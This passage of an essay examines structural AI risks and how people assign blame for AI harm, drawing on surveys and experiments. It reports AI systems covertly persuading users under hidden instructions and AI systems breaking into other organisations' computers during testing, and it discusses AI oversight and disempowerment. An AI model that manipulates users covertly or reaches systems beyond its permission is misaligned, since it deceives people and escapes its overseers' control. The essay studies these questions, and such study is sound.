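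Jedlička's objection works against any version of the theory in which nobody resists, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that companies could use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. They also warn that using one institution to restrain another can make the first more vulnerable. If a state taxes AI profits and pays its citizens an income, for example, the citizens come to rely on a state that is coming to depend less on them. Jedlička shows that opposition is likely, but not that it would be strong enough. He describes his historical cases as mainly heuristic, so they can't settle that question.

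Another objection is that gradual disempowerment either concentrates power among humans or depends on misaligned AI systems. If AI systems do what their owners want, the income they earn still goes to people, even if only a few. The leaders of the main AI companies and governments would also have strong reason to prevent their own loss of control, and there are few enough of them to negotiate. Defenders can reply that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that heads of large organisations often serve the organisation more than they direct it.

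The objection seems strong against the claim that everyone would lose power, but much weaker against the claim that most people would. This difference matters for blame, because a concentration of power has beneficiaries whom people can name, while a loss of influence shared by everyone would leave no winners to question. The beneficiaries may not have done anything wrong, and someone would still have to show which of their decisions caused the loss.

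Gradual change might also leave time to respond as problems appear, unlike a sudden takeover. But people would have to recognise the problems while they still had the power to act, and relative disempowerment would make the problems hard to recognise because so much else would be improving.

### Covert persuasion without identifiable victims

Loss of shared truth is the easiest of the three structural risks to study experimentally, at least in part. A common fear is that a company could quietly instruct its chatbot to change what millions of users believe. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, which was blatant enough for people to notice. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a much subtler version in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

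The researchers built a chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for four weeks. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups. The first kept using the ordinary chatbot. The second spent eight weeks with a version secretly instructed to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to change their minds.

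To make the results easier to picture, the researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in favour. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved the vote by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with a 95% confidence interval of -1.6 to 3.7 points, so it may have moved no votes. One open conversation moved the vote by 21 points. On a fuller scale of three questions, the covert effect was just large enough to be statistically significant and about a tenth of the size of the open one.

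Nobody can identify the people whose minds the covert chatbot changed. Suppose a woman in that group opposed the payment in August and supported it in September. The chatbot may have persuaded her, but she may also have lost her job, read an article or answered carelessly. Some people who used the ordinary chatbot will have made the same switch. The researchers could estimate the size of the effect by subtracting one group's average from the other's, but they could not tell which individuals made up the difference. If a million voters used such a chatbot and it moved the vote by one point, that would be 10,000 votes, and the voters themselves could not tell whether theirs were among them.

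Records of who saw the arguments would not help much. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw a mention of basic income. People whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but their views changed no more. A real company would also probably apply the instruction to all its users at once, so outsiders would have no unaffected group for comparison.

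The culprit behind covert persuasion could be found even though the victims may be impossible to identify, because someone has to instruct the chatbot to persuade. Velez and colleagues point out that the persuasion must show up in what the chatbot writes, so outside auditors could look for it by comparing its answers to the same questions over time. Some users also suspected it. People in the covert group rated the chatbot slightly higher on "trying to persuade" them, by 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and were a little less willing to recommend it. Covert persuasion is therefore easier to trace than the general loss of shared truth, which can happen through many forgeries and feeds without anyone ordering it.

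The small effect is also a reason not to be alarmed. Velez and colleagues chose basic income, a subject on which people's views should be easy to change, and paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. When only a third of the covert group had encountered the subject after five weeks, the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to create more openings. The chatbot still raised basic income in only about 3.4% of that group's conversations. The researchers expect even smaller effects on a more polarised issue.

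A determined company might have a larger effect, since it could train a model to be persuasive instead of relying on restrained instructions, and its users wouldn't know they were in a study. An effect of one point could also decide a close election. But the experiment measured opinions about a single policy, not whether people still agree on basic facts or trust the same sources, so it neither confirms nor rules out the wider loss of shared truth.

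### Oversight, one decision at a time

For the erosion of oversight there is no comparable experiment, only a series of decisions by different organisations. Several from 2026 affected what outsiders could learn about advanced AI systems:

- In February and March, METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI systems, ran a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies held back nothing important to its conclusions except where the text notes it.
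- In May, the US Commerce Department announced new agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Officials wanted to understand the security implications before such models reached the market, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) explains.
- In June, officials reportedly told the government's main AI testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to pause its public reports on models. Gizmodo, citing a *Wall Street Journal* story with unnamed sources, wrote that the pause would last while the administration put a new executive order into effect.
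- In August, the White House decided not to publish the framework that the order required, which sets out how the government will vet advanced models before their release. Fortune (2026) reported that only companies choosing to take part would know the details. The White House declined to comment, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).
- In November, METR published a study of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. The company said it was protecting confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers".

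Without the first two items, this would look like a story of decline. METR describes the November study as a high-access assessment, for which Anthropic shared extensive non-public data. An evaluator who sees more secrets has more to leave out, so comparing METR's two studies doesn't show that Anthropic had become more secretive. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important kinds of evidence that it could and could not discuss.

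Anthropic's reason is also serious. If the details would help competitors develop AI faster, publishing them could increase the pressures that safety researchers worry about. But readers can't check this, because Anthropic removed the evidence they would need. They have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Thompson anticipated this problem in his work on organisations. His remedy for the problem of many hands is to appoint specific overseers who must watch for faults in how an organisation works, so that people know whom to blame if the overseers miss one. The overseers need to be independent and to know the organisation well, but he warns that these requirements can conflict because "knowing more may require depending more". For example, METR learned a great deal about Anthropic, but under terms that let Anthropic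 decide how much of the non-public evidence everyone else could see.

The arrangement still allowed METR to disagree in public. Anthropic had published a report in August on the risks of automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Much of the evidence remained secret, however, so a reader would need to know about both the redactions and METR's access to understand the arrangement.

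### Power without a takeover

The recent history of power concentration consists mostly of lawful, openly announced decisions, although fiction and forecasting scenarios can give it a single dramatic moment. Jedlička writes that American governments of the 1990s and 2000s supported the information technology industry with research spending and tax relief, which helped to create a rich network of companies and investors. Firms and entrepreneurs who had profited from the internet boom later funded AI developers such as OpenAI. By 2026, he writes, seven large technology companies and a handful of others controlled leading AI research, with support from banks, venture capital funds, research organisations and government agencies.

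Reporters covered many of these steps when they happened, treating a tax break as budget news and an investment as business news, but their combined effect did not become news on any one day. Nobody announces when it passes some level, and there is no agreed way to measure it. Observers also disagree about which companies to count. Jedlička's seven companies are Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Tesla, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and he adds Oracle and Palantir as examples of the others. He doesn't name Anthropic there, although it was one of only four companies in METR's pilot study of frontier developers.

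The White House's testing framework shows how an ordinary meeting can affect the balance of power. On 4 August, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies went to Washington to review the draft. Governments often consult businesses affected by a policy, and the framework was voluntary. But the White House planned to keep it private, so those firms would know how the government intended to examine new models, while the public and many competitors would not. Semafor reported concern in the industry that firms outside the briefing might stay out of the scheme because they knew too little about it.

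Critics of the framework disagreed about who was gaining power. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", which would give officials more control over companies. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal agencies over the missing details. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety*, the nonprofit complained that outsiders don't know how companies are selected or what legal authority the reviews rest on. The framework could give more power to the state, the participating companies, or both, depending on details that the White House has kept private. Meanwhile, news organisations had a story about secrecy, which was easier to report than a gradual change in who controls AI.

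### Whether the risks are simply overstated

A simpler explanation for the missing culprit is that nothing very bad has happened. People don't blame anyone for a hypothetical future disaster. If this explanation is right, advocates who look for better ways to dramatise structural risks are working on the wrong problem.

The covert persuasion experiment supports this view for one widely shared fear. Theories of gradual catastrophe are also hard to test. If small harms may add up to a collapse at some unspecified threshold, no number of years without a collapse can prove the theory wrong. Kulveit and colleagues do report a figure that could serve as a partial test, labour's share of American GDP. It has stayed near 60% for more than a century, so it does not yet show people losing their place in the economy. A long and steep fall would be evidence for their account, although it wouldn't show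 by itself that people had also lost political influence.

The lack of a culprit is poor evidence that a risk is imaginary. Billions of people contribute to greenhouse gas emissions, most of them benefit from what they burn, and no single emission stands out. But scientists could measure the gas in the air and the rise in temperature. There is no comparable way to measure power concentration or the erosion of oversight, so both the people who fear them and the people who dismiss them have little evidence to cite. Experts rate power concentration as a severe risk, but that rating is also a judgement rather than a measurement.

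The simpler explanation works best for the imagined end states. It works less well for decisions that organisations have already made, such as withholding a framework or redacting a study, because it is on record who made them. People can contest these decisions without first settling whether they did any harm, which is still open to argument. Protect Democracy did not have to prove that oversight of AI was eroding before it went to court over one framework, and it could name the four agencies that had failed to share the details.

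## How people decide whom to blame for AI harm

Protect Democracy could name four agencies because it knew which information was missing and who had it. Most people who worry about AI start with much less information. They hear that something has gone wrong and have to decide whether it was bad luck or somebody's fault, often while the organisations involved promote their own explanations.

### From bad luck to fault

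The political scientist Deborah Stone described this contest in a 1989 article, *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas*. She wrote that people in politics argue about causes because explaining a problem also identifies to the public who is to blame and who should fix it. She sorted explanations into four kinds of *causal story*, based on whether someone deliberately guided the action and whether anyone intended the result. *Developing Causal Stories*, part of a public policy textbook, gives hurricanes and floods as examples of accidental causes, and companies that put profit before pollution control as an example of intentional ones. The table applies all four kinds to an invented case in which a benefits agency's software wrongly stops a thousand people's payments.

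| Causal story | What it claims | How someone might explain the stopped payments |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Nobody guided the action or intended the result | The software had a freak fault that no one could have predicted |
| Mechanical | Someone intended the result, but a machine or an obedient person carried it out | A minister wanted fewer claimants, and the software applied his rule to everyone |
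| Inadvertent | People acted deliberately but did not intend the result | Managers wanted to clear a backlog and never tested the software on unusual cases |
| Intentional | People acted deliberately and intended the result | Officials stopped payments that they knew they owed |

All four explanations fit the same thousand letters to claimants. The agency benefits if the harm is seen as accidental, and the claimants' lawyers will look for evidence of one of the other explanations. They don't have to prove malice, because even if the harm was inadvertent, someone should have been more careful.

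Stone classed machines that run amok as accidents, along with the weather and earthquakes. A story about a robot uprising falls into the inadvertent category instead if it includes the executives who approved the machine's release without enough testing.

She also discussed explanations that trace a problem to a complex system or a long history. She thought that, in politics, these work much like calling the problem an accident, because nobody controls the whole system and so nobody seems responsible for it. Rohin Shah has a similar worry about the word "structural".

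Stone's theory explains why organisations care so much about words like "glitch", but it rests on examples from policy disputes, so it doesn't show how often a different story changes anyone's mind.

### Anger and protest

For *Talking Politics* (1992), the sociologist William Gamson listened to 37 small groups of working people, 188 in all, discuss four political issues, including nuclear power. He concluded that political action depends partly on an *injustice frame*, a way of seeing a hardship as a wrong that particular people caused through greed, indifference or malice. People who attribute their hardship to impersonal forces tend to make the best of it, while those who attribute it to other people are more likely to get angry, which gives them a reason to act.

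Gamson studied group discussions about politics and did not measure whether the angrier groups later acted. The political scientist Debra Javeline came closer to testing this in Russia, where employers in the 1990s often went long periods without paying wages. At its worst, the crisis involved some $10 billion in unpaid wages and affected about 70% of the workforce, according to the publisher's description of her book *Protest and the Politics of Blame* (2003). Most of the affected workers did not protest.

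*The Role of Blame in Collective Action* (Javeline, 2003) analysed a nationwide survey of 2,026 Russian adults from 1998, at the height of the country's crisis over unpaid wages. Russians who blamed specific culprits, or named specific people or bodies that could solve the problem, protested more than those who did not. Organisers' efforts to mobilise people had the most effect on those who were vague about whom to blame. Javeline suggests that organisers can mobilise people partly by helping them work out whom to blame.

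Unpaid wages are a very concrete harm. A Russian miner knew exactly what he was owed and could see the effect at home, so he had no trouble recognising the harm, but deciding whom to blame was harder. *Protest and the Politics of Blame*, as summarised in Simon Clarke's review, explains that most victims blamed no specific person or institution because the issue was complicated and the likely culprits worked to avoid blame. A 2004 review of the book adds that workers could not decide on a culprit as a group. Employees who each blame someone different will find it hard to agree on where to protest.

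Most people stayed at home during the wage crisis, even though it was immediate and concrete. This suggests that distance and abstraction are not the only reasons AI risks lack political force.

Clarke, a sociologist, had serious doubts about the direction of cause and effect between blame and protest. In Javeline's own data, people who have marched are more likely to name a culprit afterwards, which indicates that blame is partly a result of protest. Someone might join a march because her friends are going and learn from the speeches whom to blame. Clarke also pointed out that the trade unions' big protests of March 1997 and April 1998 did not target anyone in particular. The slogan in 1998 was "For the Full Payment of Wages", although many demonstrators brought their own placards calling for the president to resign.

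So people can protest without a specific culprit. Clarke thought turnout might have been greater if the organisers had chosen a target, and Javeline reached a similar conclusion in a different way. The survey can't establish how much of the difference in protest came from blame, but it is good evidence that blame and protest go together, and that a severe and widely felt harm isn't enough to make people blame someone specific.

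### Does it help to identify the wrongdoer?

Javeline compared people who already differed in whom they blamed. Small and Loewenstein (2005), in *The Devil You Know*, instead ran an experiment with real money, in which they identified a wrongdoer to some participants and left him anonymous to others. The
study was a counterpart to their work on identifiable victims.

Participants played a game in which each could share money with a group, to everyone's benefit, or keep it and profit from the others' generosity. In a second round, those who had shared could spend some of their own money to punish those who had not. The researchers identified some of the offenders beforehand, without revealing anything meaningful about them. Participants punished identified offenders more harshly than unidentified ones. Their reported anger statistically accounted for the difference, which suggests that people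 get angrier at a specific offender than at an unspecified one.

Later experiments have often found that people are instead more lenient towards identified offenders. *The Influence of Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment*, Blanke and Twardawski's plan for a new study, reviews this research. Baron and Ritov expected people to punish identified offenders more, but found that people wanted to punish them less. Lewinsohn-Zamir and colleagues found greater leniency towards identified people who had committed minor offences, such as littering in a park.

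*What's in a Name?* (Barak-Corren and Lewinsohn-Zamir, 2019), the largest of the contrary studies, reports three experiments on accusations of sexual harassment with 3,988 participants. Giving only the alleged offender's first name made people regard him as more credible and moral, and less blameworthy. In one experiment, it also meant that fewer people thought the case involved harassment at all. Identifying the victim gave her no similar advantage.

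Blanke and Twardawski think the results differ because only some of the participants were victims of the offence. Small and Loewenstein's participants had lost money to the offender, so identifying him gave them someone to be angry at. In the contrary studies, people judged an offence against someone else, and knowing who the offender was may have led them to see him as a person with reasons of his own. An experiment by Kogut fits this idea: participants who imagined themselves as the victim wanted to punish an identified offender more than an unidentified one, while those who imagined themselves as the offender wanted to punish him less. The explanation is plausible, but it came after most of the results it explains, and Blanke and Twardawski proposed their study because nobody had yet compared victims directly with uninvolved observers.

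If they are right, the effect of naming an individual depends on the audience. Artists who believe a company copied their work might get angrier when they learn which manager approved it, while newspaper readers with no stake might wonder about the pressure the manager was under. Most of the public are bystanders to most AI harms, so campaigners shouldn't assume that a named engineer will attract more blame than an anonymous one.

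A company also differs from a person who cheats in a game or drops litter because it has no first name or childhood that could make people more sympathetic. These experiments don't show that people would be more lenient toward a company because they knew which one it was.

### Blame after an incident

British opinion on AI does seem to favour the company as the culprit. In August 2026, after reports that AI systems had got into other organisations' computers during internal testing, YouGov asked people in Britain who was most responsible for incidents of this kind. They answered:

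- the company that built and deployed the system: 56%
- the individual researchers or engineers involved: 14%
- government or regulators: 8%
- the company whose systems were breached: 7%
- don't know: 14%

In every age group, between 55% and 58% of people blamed the AI company. People over 65 were somewhat more likely than others to blame individual engineers, and 21% of them did so.

These figures count against the idea that people see a rogue AI as a force of nature. But they add up to 99%, so respondents almost certainly had no option to blame the AI system itself. YouGov's question also left respondents little to work out, because it described an incident, made clear that an AI system had caused it, and offered a short list of candidates to blame. The result shows that people readily pick the company when asked in this way, but not that they would reach the same conclusion on their own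 after reading a news story about a machine that "escaped".

The incidents also happened during internal tests, before any customer was involved. A survey by Lima and colleagues found that people overwhelmingly blamed algorithmic harm on developers or users. If a user had typed a dangerous instruction, respondents in the British poll would probably have shifted some of the blame from the company to that user.

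People spread blame more widely when AI contributes to a loss of shared truth. Verasight's *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* (2026) reports a March survey of 1,000 American adults, who ranked four parties by responsibility for harmful political content made with AI. Only 12% ranked the platform that carried the content first, compared with the 25% expected if people had ranked at random. About a third ranked it second, another third ranked it third, and 21% ranked it last. Most Americans apparently think platforms share the blame but another party is mainly at fault.

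### Blame and the job of fixing things

Other surveys seem to contradict YouGov's. In an American survey by David and colleagues, participants generally gave governments and individuals significantly more responsibility for governing AI than they gave corporations. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) cites that finding but reports a different one. In August 2025, the Carnegie Mellon University team asked 960 Americans who should address the potential harms of generative AI (systems that produce text or images). In their own words, 48.9% mentioned government or regulators, 46.7% AI companies, 11.6% the people who use the systems, and 7.1% the general public, while 29.5% thought the work should be shared.

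YouGov asked who was responsible for a particular kind of incident, which directs attention to the past, whereas the American surveys asked who should manage AI risks in general, which directs attention to the future. People may blame one party for a harm and still want another to deal with it. Only 8% of YouGov's respondents held government or regulators most responsible for the incidents, but 61% wanted stricter government regulation of AI testing. Most (64%) also wanted companies to be legally liable for damage their systems cause, and only 24% favoured industry self-regulation.

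Participants in the Carnegie Mellon survey often thought companies were both the most responsible and the best placed to act because, as one wrote, "They built it." They wanted government involved mainly to make the companies act.

But the type of question can't explain all the differences. Li and colleagues also asked a general question, yet companies ranked close behind government in their survey and below individuals in the one by David and colleagues. Their participants could name several parties in an open answer, while YouGov's had to choose one from a list. The surveys also differ in country, date and sample. To find out how much the question matters, a pollster would have to ask the same people both who caused a given harm and who should prevent the next one.

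People who want the government to regulate AI, like the Americans in Yeager and colleagues' survey, have said who should act but not who was at fault. People who blame a company for an incident have named who was at fault, but may not know what to ask for beyond compensation.

### What people see go wrong

Li and colleagues mainly wanted to know which failures people notice. They wrote 24 short scenarios, many based on reported incidents, about a fictional chatbot called Waso. Each participant read one. Half learned only what someone was using Waso for, such as making a list of African countries for a trivia night, and had to suggest what might go wrong. The other half also read about a failure, such as Waso's false claim that no African country begins with K.

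Participants who had to think of a failure mostly thought of bad answers, with 27.8% describing poor or unsatisfactory output and 26.7% describing *hallucination*, in which a system makes things up. They rarely mentioned how developers collect and use data, or companies' failure to explain what their systems can't do, even though the researchers had designed scenarios around these problems. In one scenario, a student asks about a current event and Waso replies with long passages from an article behind a newspaper's paywall. The answer is good, so the student would see a problem only if she wondered how the newspaper's work got into the system.

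The researchers conclude that people are most aware of failures they encounter themselves. Most of these participants used AI a great deal, and about 93% had used at least one generative AI tool. Those who had used none were more likely to mention data collection, and one of them called the technology "built on the theft of intellectual properties". The sample was not representative of Americans, and the researchers acknowledge that asking people to imagine themselves as users may have discouraged them from thinking of malicious use.

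Participants could usually notice a fault but seldom traced it to a decision. A person who sees only a wrong answer can blame "AI", or blame herself for not checking. Some participants held users responsible, and one wrote that it was "really the user's responsibility" to understand the technology's limits. Li and colleagues object that companies seldom explain those limits clearly, so this view gives users responsibility without the power to act on it.

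The gap is probably wider for the structural risks, because a contract that gives one supplier control of a ministry's records produces no output for a user to check.

### Knowing who the companies are

Someone who wants to blame "the company" also has to know which company it is. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 American adults which AI tools they had heard of. About 90% recognised ChatGPT, 83% Google Gemini, and 51% each Claude and Grok. The list gave the makers of some products in brackets, as in "Claude (Anthropic)", so the survey doesn't show whether people could have said who made them.

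They knew much less about what the companies were doing. When Verasight asked whether respondents trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. Asked about the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry, 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, and a third were unsure.

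General suspicion of the industry was common but not overwhelming. Thirty-seven percent of respondents thought AI companies did more harm than good, and 27% thought the reverse. The share who thought companies did more harm than good was 40% for oil and gas, 51% for social media and 75% for tobacco.

Verasight also asked whether various people and bodies had made respondents' own finances better or worse, which comes unusually close to measuring blame. A quarter said that AI companies had made them worse, 12% said better, and 63% saw no effect. Among adults under 30, 30% said worse. In the same survey, 72% agreed that AI would lead to fewer job opportunities. So far more people expected a harm than believed that particular companies had already hurt them. Even the smaller figure may be too high, because Verasight named the companies to people who might never have thought of them.

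Support for a remedy does not seem to depend on blame. Half of the respondents read that a senator had proposed making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a publicly owned fund, and 69% of them supported the proposal. The other half read that the senator was Bernie Sanders, and 64% of them supported it. Both figures are far above the 37% who thought the companies did more harm than good, so many people evidently support taking half of an industry's stock without thinking the industry has done anything especially wrong.

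### Whether anger has a target

If Gamson is right, anger should be a better sign of political demand than worry. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that the share of Americans who describe themselves as angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in the summer of 2026. The researchers surveyed 4,767 people for the earlier wave and 5,154 for the later one. They recruited the later sample online using quotas rather than random sampling, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but an 11-point increase is too large to be explained by chance alone.

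The figures do not show whom people are angry with. Someone who is angry about AI might blame a company that used her drawings, an employer who replaced her or a government that did nothing, or she might just feel that nobody asked her. As Malle and colleagues point out, people can be angry without blaming anyone. Small and Loewenstein's experiment suggests that a clear culprit makes people angrier, but we cannot infer from people's anger that they have a culprit in mind.

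One indirect test is whether anger accompanies demands for action. In the Rutgers survey, 59% wanted strict regulation of AI because of its risks. Even if every angry respondent was among them, about half of those who wanted strict regulation did not describe themselves as angry. The demand for regulation may come from worry, which half of Americans reported, or simply from a belief that powerful technologies need rules.

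Some of the feelings about AI in the survey may also really be feelings about the people in charge. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did, a reversal the Rutgers researchers found surprising. Both parties saw the technology change a great deal in those months, but the change of president affected them differently, as perhaps did their sense of how close AI companies were to the president. If the same thing explains some of the anger about AI, that part of the anger does have a target, though it may be an administration as much as a company. This explanation is a guess, which pollsters could check by asking angry respondents whom they are angry with.

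### Blaming the wrong people

People may also blame someone who had little to do with the harm. In *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), the political scientist Shanto Iyengar studied how television news contributes to this. He distinguished *episodic* framing, which focuses on a particular event or person, such as one unemployed father, from *thematic* framing, which describes general conditions and trends, such as factory closures across a region.

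In his experiments, Iyengar showed people either a news report about an individual case or a thematic one, then asked who was responsible for the problem. The results were clearest for poverty. People who had watched a report about a poor individual were more likely to hold poor people responsible for their poverty, while those who had watched a thematic report were more likely to blame society or the government. For unemployment, viewers tended to blame economic conditions whichever kind of report they saw, probably because they already had a settled explanation.

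This complicates the usual advice to illustrate AI risks with a single victim. One of Li and colleagues' scenarios, based on a real incident, is about a lawyer who copies a chatbot's output into court filings without checking it. Readers will probably blame the lawyer, with some justification, but they are then less likely to ask why a company sold a tool that writes convincing citations to cases that don't exist. A story about a child harmed by a chatbot could lead people to ask where the parents were. People may even blame the official who cannot explain why the software turned down a claimant, without asking who bought the software.

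Iyengar's viewers watched broadcast news in the 1980s, and most of the individuals in it had a problem but were not suing anyone. A story about a victim who is suing a company already contains an institution to blame. His results are therefore a reason to write individual stories differently, not to avoid them. The writer can show the institution's decision as well as the person it affected, for example by including the purchase, the warning that managers ignored or the missing test.

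The opposite mistake is to attribute too much power to one enemy. Sullivan, Landau and Rothschild (2010) examined this in four studies, published as *An Existential Function of Enemyship*. They proposed that people find a powerful enemy less frightening than dangers that could come from anywhere, because they can at least watch an enemy, understand it and perhaps beat it.

In one study, people who generally felt they had little control over their lives attributed more influence to a personal enemy after researchers reminded them of hazards outside their control. In another, a threat to people's sense of control strengthened their belief that a political enemy was conspiring. In a third, the tendency was strongest when society seemed disorderly. The participants already had these enemies or the researchers suggested them, so the experiments show people exaggerating an enemy's power more than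 inventing an enemy.

Diffuse AI risks seem to create good conditions for this because they are hard to control, come from many directions, and can make institutions seem to be failing. Someone facing them might decide that a single chief executive, or a rival country, is behind them all. The accusation would be specific enough to satisfy Javeline's description of blame and still be mostly wrong. Gamson saw the same danger in injustice frames. People who direct all their anger at individuals can overlook the conditions those individuals work under, and may find that removing the individuals changes very little.

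In the last of the four studies, people whose sense of control was under threat saw less risk in the world and felt more in control after thinking about an enemy whose power was unclear. A campaign that names an opponent without explaining what he did may therefore calm the people it hopes to mobilise. If the accusation also names a decision, such as the release of a product despite failed tests, people can check the claim and ask the accused to reverse the decision.

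## From general worry to political priority

A voter can blame an AI company for a harm and want the government to regulate it, but still vote based on food prices. Whether politicians act on her worry depends partly on its salience, or how important it is to her compared with other issues. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that when an issue has low salience, institutions and influential insiders mostly determine policy. A company that opposes a rule may then need to persuade only a few officials, even if most voters would support the rule.

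### How worried people are

By autumn 2026, most Americans were uneasy about AI. In late September, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, as Labow reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought it was developing too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, but only about half said so about promoting innovation.

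Other pollsters got similar results with different questions. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys, leaving out any that people could sign up for themselves. More people were negative than positive in all five. The gap was widest in a June Pew Research Center survey, where 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 9% were more excited than concerned. Roser also cites a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

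Wording affects the results even when the question is about human extinction. In an October poll for ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction as AI grows (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). That is less than half the 73% who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about it. The two figures are compatible, because someone can think extinction unlikely and still worry about it. But a campaigner who quotes only the 73% will give the impression that most Americans expect a catastrophe. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier surveys and warned that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame their questions. They also pointed out that people's views on AI don't translate directly into action.

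### Whether worry is growing

Pew has asked its question every year since 2021. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since, as Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows.

Other measures of worry have risen recently. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans in March 2026 thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. The share who expected it to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten adults in a Bentley University and Gallup survey thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Gallup (2026) describes this as a reversal after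 two years of improving attitudes.

Pew's question may miss some of the change. It offers a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", which 37% of people chose in 2026. It also can't show whether someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 has become more worried since. So the number of worried people may have levelled off while their worry has deepened, although the surveys differ too much to be sure.

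The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania has better evidence of short-term change because it interviewed most of the same people twice. It surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, including 1,241 who took part both times. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate it went from 65% to 68%. Both changes were small enough to be chance. But opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, far more than chance would explain.

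In about four months, general worry about AI hardly changed, while opposition to data centres grew quickly. A data centre has an address, an owner and usually a permit that somebody has to approve, so people who dislike it know what to ask for. The survey doesn't show that this is why opposition grew, and people may just have heard more about electricity bills. It does show that a demand related to AI can become much more popular without people becoming more pessimistic about AI in general.

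### Where AI ranks among other problems

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risks, surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that respondents ranked AI below war, unemployment, climate change and mental health in importance, yet 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. The same people gave both sets of answers, so differences between samples can't explain why concern was high but AI ranked low.

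Since then, more Americans have come to expect AI to do harm, and Ortutay and Sanders wrote in October 2026 that data centres had become prominent in major political races. AI may well rank higher than it did, but none of the 2026 questions described above compared it with war or the cost of living. AP-NORC's question about priorities only compared goals within AI policy, such as protecting workers and competing with China. The November exit poll and local ballot measures come closer to testing what influenced voters. To measure how much AI's salience has changed, a pollster would have to repeat the 2025 ranking with the same list of problems.

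The 2025 ranking may also have understated how much AI mattered to people. Trippenbach and colleagues think the public sees AI less as a separate problem than as one of several pressures that make life harder and less secure. A copywriter who has lost her clients to a chatbot might name unemployment as the most important problem, and the pollster would record nothing about AI. In one of Seismic's focus groups, a participant from Illinois who was talking about AI complained that rich people in technology "just see dollar signs". Given a list of problems, the same person might well have ticked "inequality" or "the economy".

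An issue can also matter politically because a minority cares about it strongly. Seismic sorted its respondents into 20 groups by their attitudes and picked out those that worried about AI and tended to vote, protest or sign petitions. Among these, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI a lot and fear for their own jobs, while the "World Guardians" feel safer at work but worry about society and future generations. Seismic estimates that the two groups include about 51 million people across the five countries. But it chose them partly because they were already politically active, so their activity doesn't show that worrying about AI made them act.

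Internet searches are another rough measure of public attention. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a widely reported statement warning of that risk. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press covered the suicides of people who had used chatbots. People search for many reasons, and the researchers acknowledge that search data is volatile and may not predict lasting political activity. Still, the pattern suggests that people became curious about regulation after reading about particular deaths rather than after experts warned of extinction.

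### Why a worried person might rank AI low

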